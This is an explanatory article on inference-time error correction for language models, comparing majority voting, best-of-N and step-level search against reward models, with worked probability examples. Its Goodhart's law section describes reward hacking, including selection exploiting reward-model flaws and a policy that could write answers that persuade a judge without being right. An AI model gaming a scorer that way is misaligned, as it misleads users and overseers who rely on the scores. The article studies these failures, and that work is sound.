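# Repeated Sampling and Search Against a Reward Model: Which Corrects Errors From Proxy Objectives at Inference Time

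## The setting: a fixed model, a true goal and a proxy for it

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece at random from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far, so it can give different answers to the same question. Developers usually improve answers by training, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They can also leave the weights fixed and use more computation while the model is answering, a stage called inference time or test time. The model then makes many attempts at a question instead of one, and some procedure has to turn them into a single answer.

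Most such procedures either count answers or grade attempts. A majority vote returns the most common answer, while a search grades finished or unfinished attempts and keeps the ones with high grades. Counting cancels mistakes that the model makes only occasionally, while grading can correct even a mistake that it makes most of the time, if the grades are sound. In most applications, the grades only approximate what people want from an answer.

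### Policies, goals and proxies

In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this to language models. The prompt x is the situation, the response y is the action, and the policy π(y | x) is the probability that the model produces y in reply to x. Here the policy is always a fixed language model, treated as a distribution over answers to one question. Different texts can give the same answer. For example, two solutions to an arithmetic problem may share no sentence but both end in 18. If only the final number matters, the probability of answering 18 is the sum of the probabilities of all solutions that end in 18.

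The true objective is what people want from an answer, such as a proof that holds or advice that serves the person who asked. Measuring it tends to be slow or expensive. An OpenAI post gives two examples, the helpfulness of a response and the accuracy of a factual claim, both of which take careful human checking. OpenAI therefore trains a second model to predict human preferences and optimises for its predictions. A measurable objective that replaces the true one in this way is a proxy objective. Goodhart's law, the standard warning about proxies, is that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

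A scorer is anything that grades candidate answers, such as a suite of tests for a computer program or another language model acting as judge. A checker is a scorer that only accepts or rejects. Many papers call it a verifier, though some use that word for scorers that give numbers as well. A reward model is a scorer that developers train to give a number, often from comparisons. Human raters see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training adjusts the scores r until they reproduce the raters' choices as closely as possible. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that raters prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

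1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(y₁) − r(y₂).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. An answer that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by 3 points has about a 95% chance. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding the same amount to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, as Liu and colleagues point out. A score of 4.2 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

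Such a score can differ from the true objective in two ways. Raters may prefer a confident, well-organized answer that is wrong, and the reward model may mispredict what raters prefer. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that no proxy reward is perfect, because high-quality labels are scarce and goals like safety are hard to quantify. Test suites have the same weakness to a lesser degree, since a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input.

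Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a reward model's error as the squared gap between its score and the true reward, averaged over the answers that the policy produces. A reward model can have a low average error and still badly misjudge some rare answer, because rare answers have little weight in the average.

### Random and systematic error

Measurement scientists have long divided error into systematic and random parts. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the field's standard vocabulary, defines systematic error as the component that in repeated measurements "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" and random error as the component that varies unpredictably.

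Suppose a bathroom scale reads 2 kg too heavy on average, and its readings vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg. The constant 2 kg error is the bias, and the square of the standard deviation is the variance. The mean squared error is the bias squared plus the variance, or 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. If the owner averages a hundred readings, the variance falls to 0.0025 but the bias stays the same, so the mean squared error falls only to 4.0025. To detect the bias, the owner needs something other than the scale's own readings, such as an object of known weight.

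Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply the same division to a fixed language model that answers the same question many times. On a multiple-choice question, bias is the tendency to pick one particular wrong option, and variance is the tendency to pick inconsistently. They sampled 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and averaged the model's probabilities over groups of E answers, with E up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to 1/E, but bias did not change.

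A model's answers can vary for reasons other than error. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, point out that a model may give conflicting answers because the question has several reasonable readings or because the choice doesn't matter. They also dispute what Hägele and colleagues conclude about larger models. Neither objection affects the arithmetic of averaging, and both are much weaker for questions with one clear right answer.

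Final answers such as "Paris" and "Lyon" cannot be averaged as weights in kilograms can, but repeated sampling shows how often the policy gives each one. Random errors spread over many different wrong answers, with a few samples each, while a systematic error concentrates on one. The distinction is therefore a matter of degree. A policy that gives the same wrong answer in 45% of its samples has a systematic error, even though nobody could predict the next sample.

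### Three meanings of repeated sampling

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) did much to popularise the term "repeated sampling", which now covers three methods: drawing many answers in the hope that one is right, voting among them, and picking the one with the best score.

The hope that one is right has its own measure, coverage, also called pass@N: the chance that at least one of N samples is correct. If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. To estimate it from data, Brown and colleagues draw a large pool of samples for each problem and work out what share of all possible groups of N from that pool would contain a correct one. Coverage approaches 100% for any policy that gives the right answer some probability, however small, if the budget is large enough. But it is a measurement and not a method, since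 it takes an answer key to know which sample was the right one. (Huang and colleagues use the same word for a theoretical quantity, which compares the probabilities that an ideal policy and the actual one give to good answers. Here it always means pass@N.)

The gap between how often a correct answer appears among the samples and how often it is selected can be very large. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by 2024 standards and a very weak one by today's, on competition-style problems from the MATH benchmark. Increasing the number of samples per problem from 100 to 10,000 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the largest gain from any selection method, whether by vote or by reward model, was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Lucky guesses could inflate coverage, so they also read 105 of the model's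 worked solutions that reached correct answers on easier, grade-school problems, and found that more than 90% used valid reasoning.

Majority voting for language models goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). The model writes out its reasoning many times, and a short program extracts the final answer from each attempt and picks the most common one. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%, with no further training and no second model. The method needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out most essays and letters. It also assumes that faulty lines of reasoning agree with each other less often than sound ones do. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) warns that voting entrenches the error when a model applies the same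 wrong rule every time.

Best-of-N sampling draws N complete answers, grades each with a scorer, and returns the one with the highest score. It works on open-ended text because the answers don't have to match. If some samples share a final answer, a hybrid method can add up the scores for each distinct answer and return the one with the largest total, so that frequency and score both count.

Step-level search scores answers before they are complete. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called beam search. The model might write 16 possible first steps of a solution, and a reward model trained to judge single steps estimates how likely each is to lead to a correct result. The procedure keeps the best four and has the model write four continuations of each, which gives 16 unfinished solutions to score in the next round. It repeats this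 until the solutions are complete or 40 rounds have passed, and then chooses among the finished candidates.

Best-of-N has more in common with step-level search than with voting, although voting and best-of-N both begin with the same N draws from the model and *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) presents them side by side. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) treats best-of-N as beam search of depth one, with the whole answer as its single step, which makes it the simplest search against a scorer. For correcting errors, the important distinction is therefore whether a method relies on how often the policy produces each answer, as voting does, or on a signal from outside the policy, as both searches do. The main difference between the searches is that best-of-N uses the scorer only to choose among finished answers, while step-level search also uses it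 to influence what the policy writes next.

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) offers some evidence that the source of the signal matters. For each of three open models, Ma and Zhang took a majority vote over 16 responses to each of 150 competition-mathematics questions. They then gathered eight more attempts from the same model and changed the answer only if enough of these agreed on a different one. When the eight attempts used ordinary reasoning, they rarely changed the answer. When the model wrote programs and a computer ran them, requiring six of the eight to agree corrected 2.59 wrong votes per hundred cases and overturned no correct ones. The gain is small, and Ma and Zhang did not establish that running the programs caused it, but it is consistent with the idea that more samples from the same source mostly repeat what earlier ones showed.

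### Where an error can sit

An outside signal helps only so far as its mistakes differ from the policy's, so it matters where a given error sits.

The error may be in the policy alone. For example, the model might habitually make a sign error, while a scorer that substitutes the result back into the equation gives the wrong answer a low grade every time.

The error may be in the scorer alone, so that it gives high scores to something the policy seldom writes. Snell and colleagues saw this when they trained a step-by-step reward model on a public set of human judgements. Even plain best-of-N sampling easily exploited the model's flaws. They guessed that this happened because the judgements were of solutions by GPT-4, which differ from the PaLM 2 solutions they wanted to grade.

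The error may also be in both the policy and the scorer. A scorer is often a language model trained on similar data, and sometimes it is the policy grading its own work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Those models were answering questions, not grading answers, but a judge built on one of them could well approve the wrong option that the others chose.

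### A running example

Suppose a policy is given a question with one correct answer, A. Its most common wrong answer is B, and it occasionally gives five others, C to G.

| Answer | Chance in one sample | Expected number in ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 30% | 3 |
| B (favourite wrong answer) | 45% | 4.5 |
| C, D, E, F, G (wrong) | 5% each | 0.5 each |

A single sample gives the right answer, A, 30% of the time. Systematic error puts 45% of samples on the wrong answer B, and the remaining 25% are scattered across other wrong answers. Ten samples contain A with probability 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, and B with probability 1 − 0.55^10, or 99.7%. Nearly every batch of ten therefore contains both, and whether the method returns A depends on how it chooses among the samples.

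The example is invented, but questions of this kind are common. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, the vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 responses was correct in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, a correct response was available 43% of the time. In the other 57%, no way of selecting from those responses could have found the correct answer.

Suppose we also have a scorer, which can be one of three kinds. A sound scorer grades A highest. A flawed one grades A above B but overrates C, which the policy gives only one time in twenty. The third makes the same mistake as the policy and grades B highest. For each scorer, we can ask what best-of-N returns and whether a larger N makes the result better or worse. We can also ask what a majority vote returns after ten samples and after a thousand, and whether a step-level search, which grades partial solutions, keeps the ones that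 would lead to A.

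## Majority voting and errors the model repeats

In the running example, ten samples almost always include the correct answer, A, but a majority vote over them returns A only about 28% of the time, slightly less often than a single sample does. With a hundred samples, that falls to about 4%. Adding samples makes the vote more predictable, but it converges on B, a wrong answer.

### Where the vote converges

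Let p_k be the probability that the policy gives answer k. Suppose that one answer, the mode, is more probable than any other, and let d be its lead over the runner-up. By the law of large numbers, the share of N samples that give answer k approaches p_k as N grows. The mode wins the vote whenever every answer's share differs from its p_k by less than d/2. The probability of this approaches 1 as N grows, so the vote converges to the mode.

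This proof does not depend on which answer is correct. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, use the same argument to show that voting accuracy falls to zero whenever some wrong answer is more probable than the right one. They found such a case when they tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on three problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On two of the problems, accuracy rose with the number of votes and then levelled off. On problem 3 it fell steadily, because the model gave the wrong answer, 2, more often than the correct answer, 4. They ran only five trials per problem, so the exact curves are rough, but accuracy moved in the direction the proof predicts.

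The speed of convergence depends on the margin. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, derive a bound in a few steps. Take two answers a and b with p_a > p_b. Count +1 for each sample that gives a, −1 for each that gives b and 0 for the rest, so that the total, D, is a's lead. For any t > 0, Markov's inequality gives

P(D ≤ 0) ≤ (p_a e^(−t) + p_b e^t + 1 − p_a − p_b)^N.

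The right-hand side is smallest when e^(2t) = p_a/p_b, and the expression in brackets then equals 1 − (√p_a − √p_b)². Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), the chance that a fails to lead b is at most e^(−N(√p_a − √p_b)²). If answer 1 is the mode, adding up these chances over all its rivals gives

P(the vote returns answer 1) ≥ 1 − Σ e^(−N(√p₁ − √p_k)²), summed over every other answer k.

In the running example, the mode is B, with 45%, and the next most likely answer is A, with 30%. The squared difference between the square roots of these probabilities is about 0.0152. The five rare answers add almost nothing to the sum, so the vote returns B with probability at least 78% at N = 100 and about 99% at N = 300. At N = 1,000, the chance that A wins is less than one in three million. These figures are bounds, and B's actual probability of winning is higher, about 96% at N = 100.

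Majority voting needs far more samples when the two leading answers are almost equally likely. If the model gave them 31% and 30% of the time, it would take more than 50,000 samples for the bound to guarantee the more likely one a 99% chance of winning the vote. With ordinary numbers of samples, the vote is close to a coin toss between the two, whichever of them is right.

### Juries and correlated votes

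In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a result, now known as the jury theorem, about when many fallible votes add up to a reliable verdict. Suppose that each juror independently picks the right one of two verdicts with probability p. If p is above one half, the chance of a correct majority approaches 1 as the jury grows. With p = 0.6, a jury of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a jury of 101 about 98%. If p is below one half, larger juries do worse, so a single juror is best.

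This is the two-answer case of convergence to the mode. With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with much less than half the votes. If the 45% of samples that go to B were instead spread evenly over nine wrong answers, A would win with 30%.

The assumption of independence has drawn the most criticism. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors usually see the same evidence, so their votes share a cause other than the defendant's guilt or innocence. A misleading fingerprint can then fool a thousand jurors as easily as twelve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes later theorems in which even arbitrarily large groups remain fallible.

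A common way to express the effect of shared causes is an effective number of votes. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the average of N votes is as noisy as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gives the example of eight votes at ρ = 0.3, which count as only 2.6. An unlimited number of votes would count as 1/ρ, or 3.3.

That seems to contradict the proof above, which treated samples as independent. The two fit together because they describe different situations. Once the question is fixed, samples really are independent: each is a fresh draw from the same distribution, and the first reveals nothing about the second that the probabilities don't already contain. The correlation appears when one looks across questions. If the first sample is right, the question is probably an easy one, so the second sample is probably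 right too. Write p_q for the chance of a correct sample on question q and p̄ for its average over all questions. The correlation between two samples on a randomly chosen question is then

ρ = Var(p_q) / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

Suppose a test consists of yes-or-no questions, and the policy is right 90% of the time on half of them and 30% of the time on the other half. A single sample is right 60% of the time on average, and ρ is 0.375. As the number of samples grows, the majority vote becomes right on every question in the first half and wrong on every question in the second, so its accuracy converges to 50%, lower than that of a single sample. Applying the jury theorem to the 60% average would wrongly predict that a large vote is almost perfect.

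Nitarach also estimated ρ within single problems and found it negative in all 19 cases. Nitarach took this as a sign that the models' wrong answers scatter widely, but the estimate cannot show that, because it equals −1/(N − 1) for any N attempts with mixed results, however many are correct. Eight such attempts always give −0.143.

### Better on average, worse on most questions

In the first experiments, in 2022, Wang and colleagues tested voting on four language models and found that it raised accuracy on nearly every task. For one version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the gains included 12 percentage points on algebra questions, 11 on a set of word problems and 6 on questions that require everyday knowledge. The exceptions were consistent with the mathematics of voting. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four words, one model scored 0% and another 8.2%, both with and without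 voting.

On harder questions, majority voting can lower accuracy more often than it raises it. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew at least 64 samples from each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, for each of the 198 four-option science questions in GPQA Diamond. A 64-sample vote had lower expected accuracy than a single sample on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

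Both can be true because voting pushes accuracy on each question towards 0 or 100%, and on hard questions accuracy can rise further than it can fall. A question that the policy gets right 20% of the time can lose at most 20 points. One that it gets right 50% of the time, with the wrong answers split among the other options, can gain 50. Suppose a set of ten questions has six of the first kind, where the most common answer is wrong, and four of the second. A single sample is right 32% of the time on average. A very large vote gets four of the ten questions right, or 40%, although it lowers accuracy on the other six. Bahuguna's data are lopsided in the same way. The largest loss on any question was 47 points, while a few questions gained 66 or more.

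The headline percentages count every drop, so a question that goes from 2% to 0% counts as harmed just like one that loses 40 points. Llama also scored barely above the 25% expected from blind guessing, so it is unsurprising when its most common answer is wrong. Qwen is the better evidence, and Bahuguna registered the prediction in advance and confirmed it on 151 held-out questions. On those questions, voting left Qwen's average accuracy unchanged at 31.8%, so the modest overall gain came from the other 47.

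A mixture of easy and hard questions also explains why accuracy on a benchmark can rise and then fall as votes are added, a pattern that Bahuguna credits to Chen and colleagues (2024). The majority settles on the right answer within a few votes if that answer leads by a wide margin, but takes longer to settle on a wrong one if the right answer trails narrowly. Accuracy therefore rises before it falls. Because average accuracy combines corrected and newly introduced errors, Ma and Zhang count them separately.

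### Reasoning makes the remaining errors more alike

Bahuguna's two models answer without the long written reasoning that newer models produce first. Reasoning makes a model more accurate, but it might also make its errors more alike. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one cannot isolate this effect, since the two usually differ in size and training as well. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, instead used Qwen3, a family of models whose reasoning can be turned on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi sampled eight answers per question in each mode, from an 8-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter version, on five benchmarks.

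The measure of interest is the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples for a question are the same. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)), summed over the wrong answers.

Suppose ten samples in the running example give A three times, B five times, and C and D once each. Seven samples are wrong, and the index is (5 × 4)/(7 × 6), or about 0.48. It would be 0 if the seven wrong samples were all different and 1 if they were all B.

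Turning reasoning on raised the index in all ten comparisons, with a median rise of 0.133. On GPQA Diamond, the smaller model's index rose from 0.650 to 0.771. On MATH-500, where answers are open-ended, the same model produced 339 distinct answers with reasoning and 522 without. Reasoning also reduces the number of errors, so the remaining errors might simply come from harder questions. To check this, Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions where both modes made at least two errors. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough of these questions; the larger model had too few on one benchmark. Single comparisons have wide margins of error, so the evidence is mainly that the index rose consistently.

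On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of using one removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning models and the others. Reasoning models gained only 1.1 points, compared with 3.5 for the others, because they had much less room to improve. The share of errors removed was similar even though the reasoning models' errors were more concentrated, which should make voting less useful.

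Althoubi explains this by looking at the questions on which fewer than half the samples are correct. On all other questions, the right answer wins however the errors are distributed, so the distribution of errors can change the result only on these. In the Qwen3 comparisons, they made up 36.9% of questions without reasoning and 13.6% with it. Reasoning leaves far fewer of these questions but appears to make voting less effective on them, and the two effects roughly cancel in the average. Voting found the right answer on 9.8% of these questions for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

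### Errors that every sample repeats

In the extreme case, every sample gives the same wrong answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. For each question, they took the model's default answer, generated with randomness switched off, and drew 15 more with randomness on. They counted an error as self-consistent if the default answer was wrong and all 15 others matched it in meaning. They tested nine models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and school-science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more. As models improve, a growing share of their errors may therefore be ones that majority voting cannot correct.

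Tan and colleagues then tested methods for spotting wrong answers. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely the samples differ in meaning, scored 0.8820 on Llama-3.1-8B's inconsistent errors on the science questions. It scored 0.4608 on the model's self-consistent errors, slightly worse than guessing.

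That failure is nearly true by definition, since a method that looks for disagreement cannot find any when every sample agrees. But other methods also did worse on self-consistent errors. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.7625 on inconsistent errors and 0.6251 on self-consistent ones. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.9249 and 0.7917. Giving the classifier the activations of a second model that had read the same answer raised its score on self-consistent errors to 0.8659. Tan and colleagues tried this because different models seldom shared self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B made the same consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. This also supports letting different models vote together, although their errors sometimes overlap more.

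### Agreement and confidence as warning signs

A defender of voting might reply that when the most common answer is wrong, it does little harm if the samples show signs of the error. A narrow margin or a hedged answer could be a reason to distrust the vote.

In Althoubi's study, the degree of agreement among samples separated right from wrong answers well for the two Qwen3 models. On the same scale from guessing to perfect, it scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on MATH-500 and between 0.80 and 0.90 on the other four benchmarks taken together. Much of that comes from telling easy questions from hard ones. On hard questions, high agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. For Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, agreement scored only 0.605 on GPQA Diamond, although lucky guesses would have limited even an ideal signal to 0.735. Bahuguna found that when at least 75% of Qwen2.5-7B's samples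 agreed on a GPQA Diamond question, the shared answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama-3-8B the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than when its samples were most divided.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that agreement and correctness were positively correlated in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, but never above 0.6. According to Althoubi, that study found GPT-4.1 wrong on 48% of GPQA Diamond questions where its agreement exceeded 80%. The samples came from students' separately submitted runs, which did not record the exact model version, so the 48% is approximate.

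Stronger models also repeat errors. Bahuguna cites work by Zhang and colleagues (2026) on GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. Of their errors, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 when the researchers reworded the questions without changing their meaning.

Bahuguna also used agreement to decide how many samples to take. The procedure drew eight samples and accepted their most common answer if at least six gave it. Otherwise it took a vote over 64. Accuracy was within 0.2 points of always taking the larger vote, and none of the 22 settings tried did meaningfully better. The procedure saved about a third of the samples, but it had little chance of correcting systematic errors because both branches end in a vote, and a vote over eight samples tends towards the same mode as a vote over 64.

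Confidence, measured by the probability the model gives the option letter it chose, has a different weakness. Bahuguna looked at Qwen samples that disagreed with the most common answer to their question. The median odds in favour of the sample's own letter over the nearest alternative were at least 780 million to one. The model's reasoning seems to have determined the letter by the time the model writes it, so the probability is little indication of whether that reasoning was sound.

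Across the whole benchmark, correct samples showed very high confidence slightly more often than incorrect ones (82.0% against 76.2%), but within a single question the difference vanished. A vote is between answers to the same question, so a signal that only identifies easy questions can't be used to choose the better answer, though it can be used to warn users to be careful.

Weighting votes by confidence has a poor record. In the original 2022 experiments, Wang and colleagues weighted each answer by the probability the model gave it, adjusted for length. The weighted vote got 74.1% on grade-school problems, compared with 74.4% for the plain vote. Althoubi made 280 comparisons between a weighted and a plain vote, using seven weighting methods, eight model configurations and five benchmarks. None showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. The two votes gave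 the same result 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites a contrary result from CISC, a method that weights samples by the model's own assessment of its confidence and matches or beats plain voting with fewer samples. The findings conflict less than they seem to. Althoubi's results held the number of samples at eight, so they are compatible with reaching the same accuracy with fewer samples. Bahuguna also notes that the signals used in CISC distinguish right from wrong samples within a question, unlike the probability of the option letter. Even so, weights can overturn only fairly close votes. In the running example, B gets one and a half times as many samples as A, so A wins only if its samples have more than one and a half times the average weight of B's.

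Another promising signal requires extra computation. Bahuguna describes experiments by Iwase and colleagues (2026), who cut a model's reasoning short and had the model complete it again. Correct reasoning led back to its original answer more often than wrong reasoning did in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The signal's strength ranged from 0.54 (barely better than guessing) to 0.80.

### Varying the prompt

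If repeated samples share an error because they all start from the same prompt, using different prompts might avoid it. When samples come from several prompts in equal numbers, the vote converges to the most probable answer in the average of their distributions. Suppose a second prompt leaves A at 30% in the running example but swaps the shares of B and C, so that C has 45% and B has 5%. Averaged over the two prompts, A still has 30%, while B and C have 25% each, so A wins the vote. Varying the prompt therefore helps if the most common wrong answer changes from prompt to prompt and the right answer keeps its share.

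The available experiments suggest that this seldom happens. Nitarach tried varying the prompt with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on 50 olympiad-level problems from a public competition. With eight attempts per problem and one standard prompt, voting solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. With three mixtures of the standard prompt and others, such as "work backwards" or "try small cases first", it solved 40, 40 and 38. Variety therefore brought no large gain. The results don't establish Nitarach's stronger conclusion that more diversity makes performance worse, because each mixture had a single run and repeated runs of the standard prompt had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems.

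In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, prompts containing different ideas for solving each problem. Some ideas came from the model itself and some from three other models. On competition-style mathematics, the varied prompts raised coverage at 100 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, from 73% to 79%. They gave no consistent improvement when the final answer was chosen by majority vote. A correct answer that appears only once in 100 samples is enough for the problem to count towards coverage, but it adds only one vote.

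## Best-of-N selection and Goodhart's law

Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring of N samples, regardless of how often each answer appears. It can therefore recover a correct answer that appears only once in a hundred samples, provided the scorer ranks that answer highest.

Suppose the scorer in the running example always ranks A, the correct answer, first. Best-of-N then fails only if none of the samples gives A, so its success rate equals coverage. With ten samples, that rate is 97%, compared with 28% for a majority vote. The policy's tendency to answer B uses up samples but does no other harm. Even if each sample had only a 1% chance of being correct, best-of-N would succeed 63% of the time at N = 100 and 95% at N = 300.

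Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, give the exact probability of every outcome when no two answers have the same score. Let F(y) be the chance that a single sample scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Then

P(best-of-N returns y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

The first term is the chance that all N samples score no higher than y. The second subtracts the chance that they all score lower than y.

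The same formula applies to a bad scorer, such as one that ranks the rare wrong answer C first and A second. For A, F is 0.95 and F⁻ is 0.65, so best-of-N returns A 66% of the time at N = 6, 59% at N = 10 and less than 1% at N = 100. At N = 100 it returns C 99.4% of the time, although the policy gives C in only 5% of samples. So although best-of-N can correct the policy's most common mistake, it can also make a rare mistake the usual answer.

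*WebGPT* (2021) reports an early result with human judges for an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web. The judges preferred the answer that a reward model scored highest out of 64 to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. The reward model would score the best of 64 higher than a fresh sample about 98% of the time, because the fresh sample has only a 1 in 65 chance of being the best of all 65. Some of the difference comes from ordinary disagreement among judges, and some from errors in the reward model.

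### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

In a 1975 remark about British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern in data is likely to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to control something. In best-of-N, the pattern is that answers with higher scores tend to be better, and the pressure increases with N. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which such a pattern can fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

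Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. A reward model might give two equally good summaries scores of 2.1 and 1.6 because of trivial differences in wording. The top-scoring answer among many therefore tends to be both good and scored too high by chance. Selection alone can cause this, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid it.

Selection alone can also cause extremal failures, in which it reaches answers so unusual that the relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and heavy selection will then favour rambling. They had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred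 short ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that human raters can also introduce this bias, since they often prefer longer answers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failures to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers extremal failures harder to anticipate.

Causal failures require someone to intervene on the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If a developer told the policy to apologise in every answer, the scores would rise but the answers would be no better. Best-of-N does not intervene like this, because it only chooses among answers that the policy has already written. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*,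 distinguishes causal failures by the fact that they disappear when one samples and selects instead of intervening. Best-of-N may still pick too many apologetic answers, but Manheim and Garrabrant would class that as regressional or extremal. Gao and colleagues use "causal" more loosely, to include selection on any feature that correlates with quality without contributing to it.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. For example, a policy that can predict how a judge will react might write answers that persuade the judge without being right. Selection helps such an agent if one already exists, because the most persuasive of many attempts gets the highest score. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that their measurements might not extend to more capable ones.

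### The winner's curse

In an auction, the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, and so pays too much. Khalaf and colleagues apply this "winner's curse" to best-of-N, where the selected answer is often one whose score is too high.

Suppose an answer's score is S = G + E, where G is its true quality and E is the scorer's error. Let G and E be independent standard normal variables. S then has a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the highest score among 100 answers averages about 2.51 × √2, or 3.55.

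For normal variables with mean 0, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

E[G | S = s] = s × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E)).

Here the two variances are equal, so on average half of the score is quality and half is luck. The winner's expected quality is therefore about 1.77.

| N | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Average quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
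| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

As N grows, the winner's score overstates its quality by more and more, but in this example the quality also keeps rising. Because noise makes selection less efficient, this scorer needs 100 samples to achieve what a perfect scorer would with about 16. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) reports the same growing overstatement in models that control robots.

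Someone who knows the two variances can correct the estimate by halving every score. This does not change the order of the answers, so the highest-scoring answer is still the best choice.

This form of the winner's curse therefore cannot explain a fall in quality. Gao and colleagues agree, and argue that the falls they observe must come from noise with a different distribution or from another kind of Goodhart failure. Simulations in *Whether or Where?* (2026) produce a fall when very large errors are common enough, and *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that even normally distributed scores can produce one if they vary more for wrong answers than for right ones.

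### How far selection moves from the policy

The number of samples is an awkward measure of pressure, because going from 1 sample to 10 changes the result far more than going from 1,000 to 1,009. Researchers therefore often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the policy's own distribution. If P(y) is the policy's probability of answer y and P_N(y) is the probability that best-of-N returns it, then

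KL = Σ P_N(y) log(P_N(y) / P(y)), summed over all answers.

There is a simple formula for best-of-N if each individual text is very unlikely and no two have the same score. Give every answer a rank u between 0 and 1 according to its score. A single sample's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, and the highest of N ranks has probability density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) over this density. Since the average of log u is −1/N, the result is

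KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

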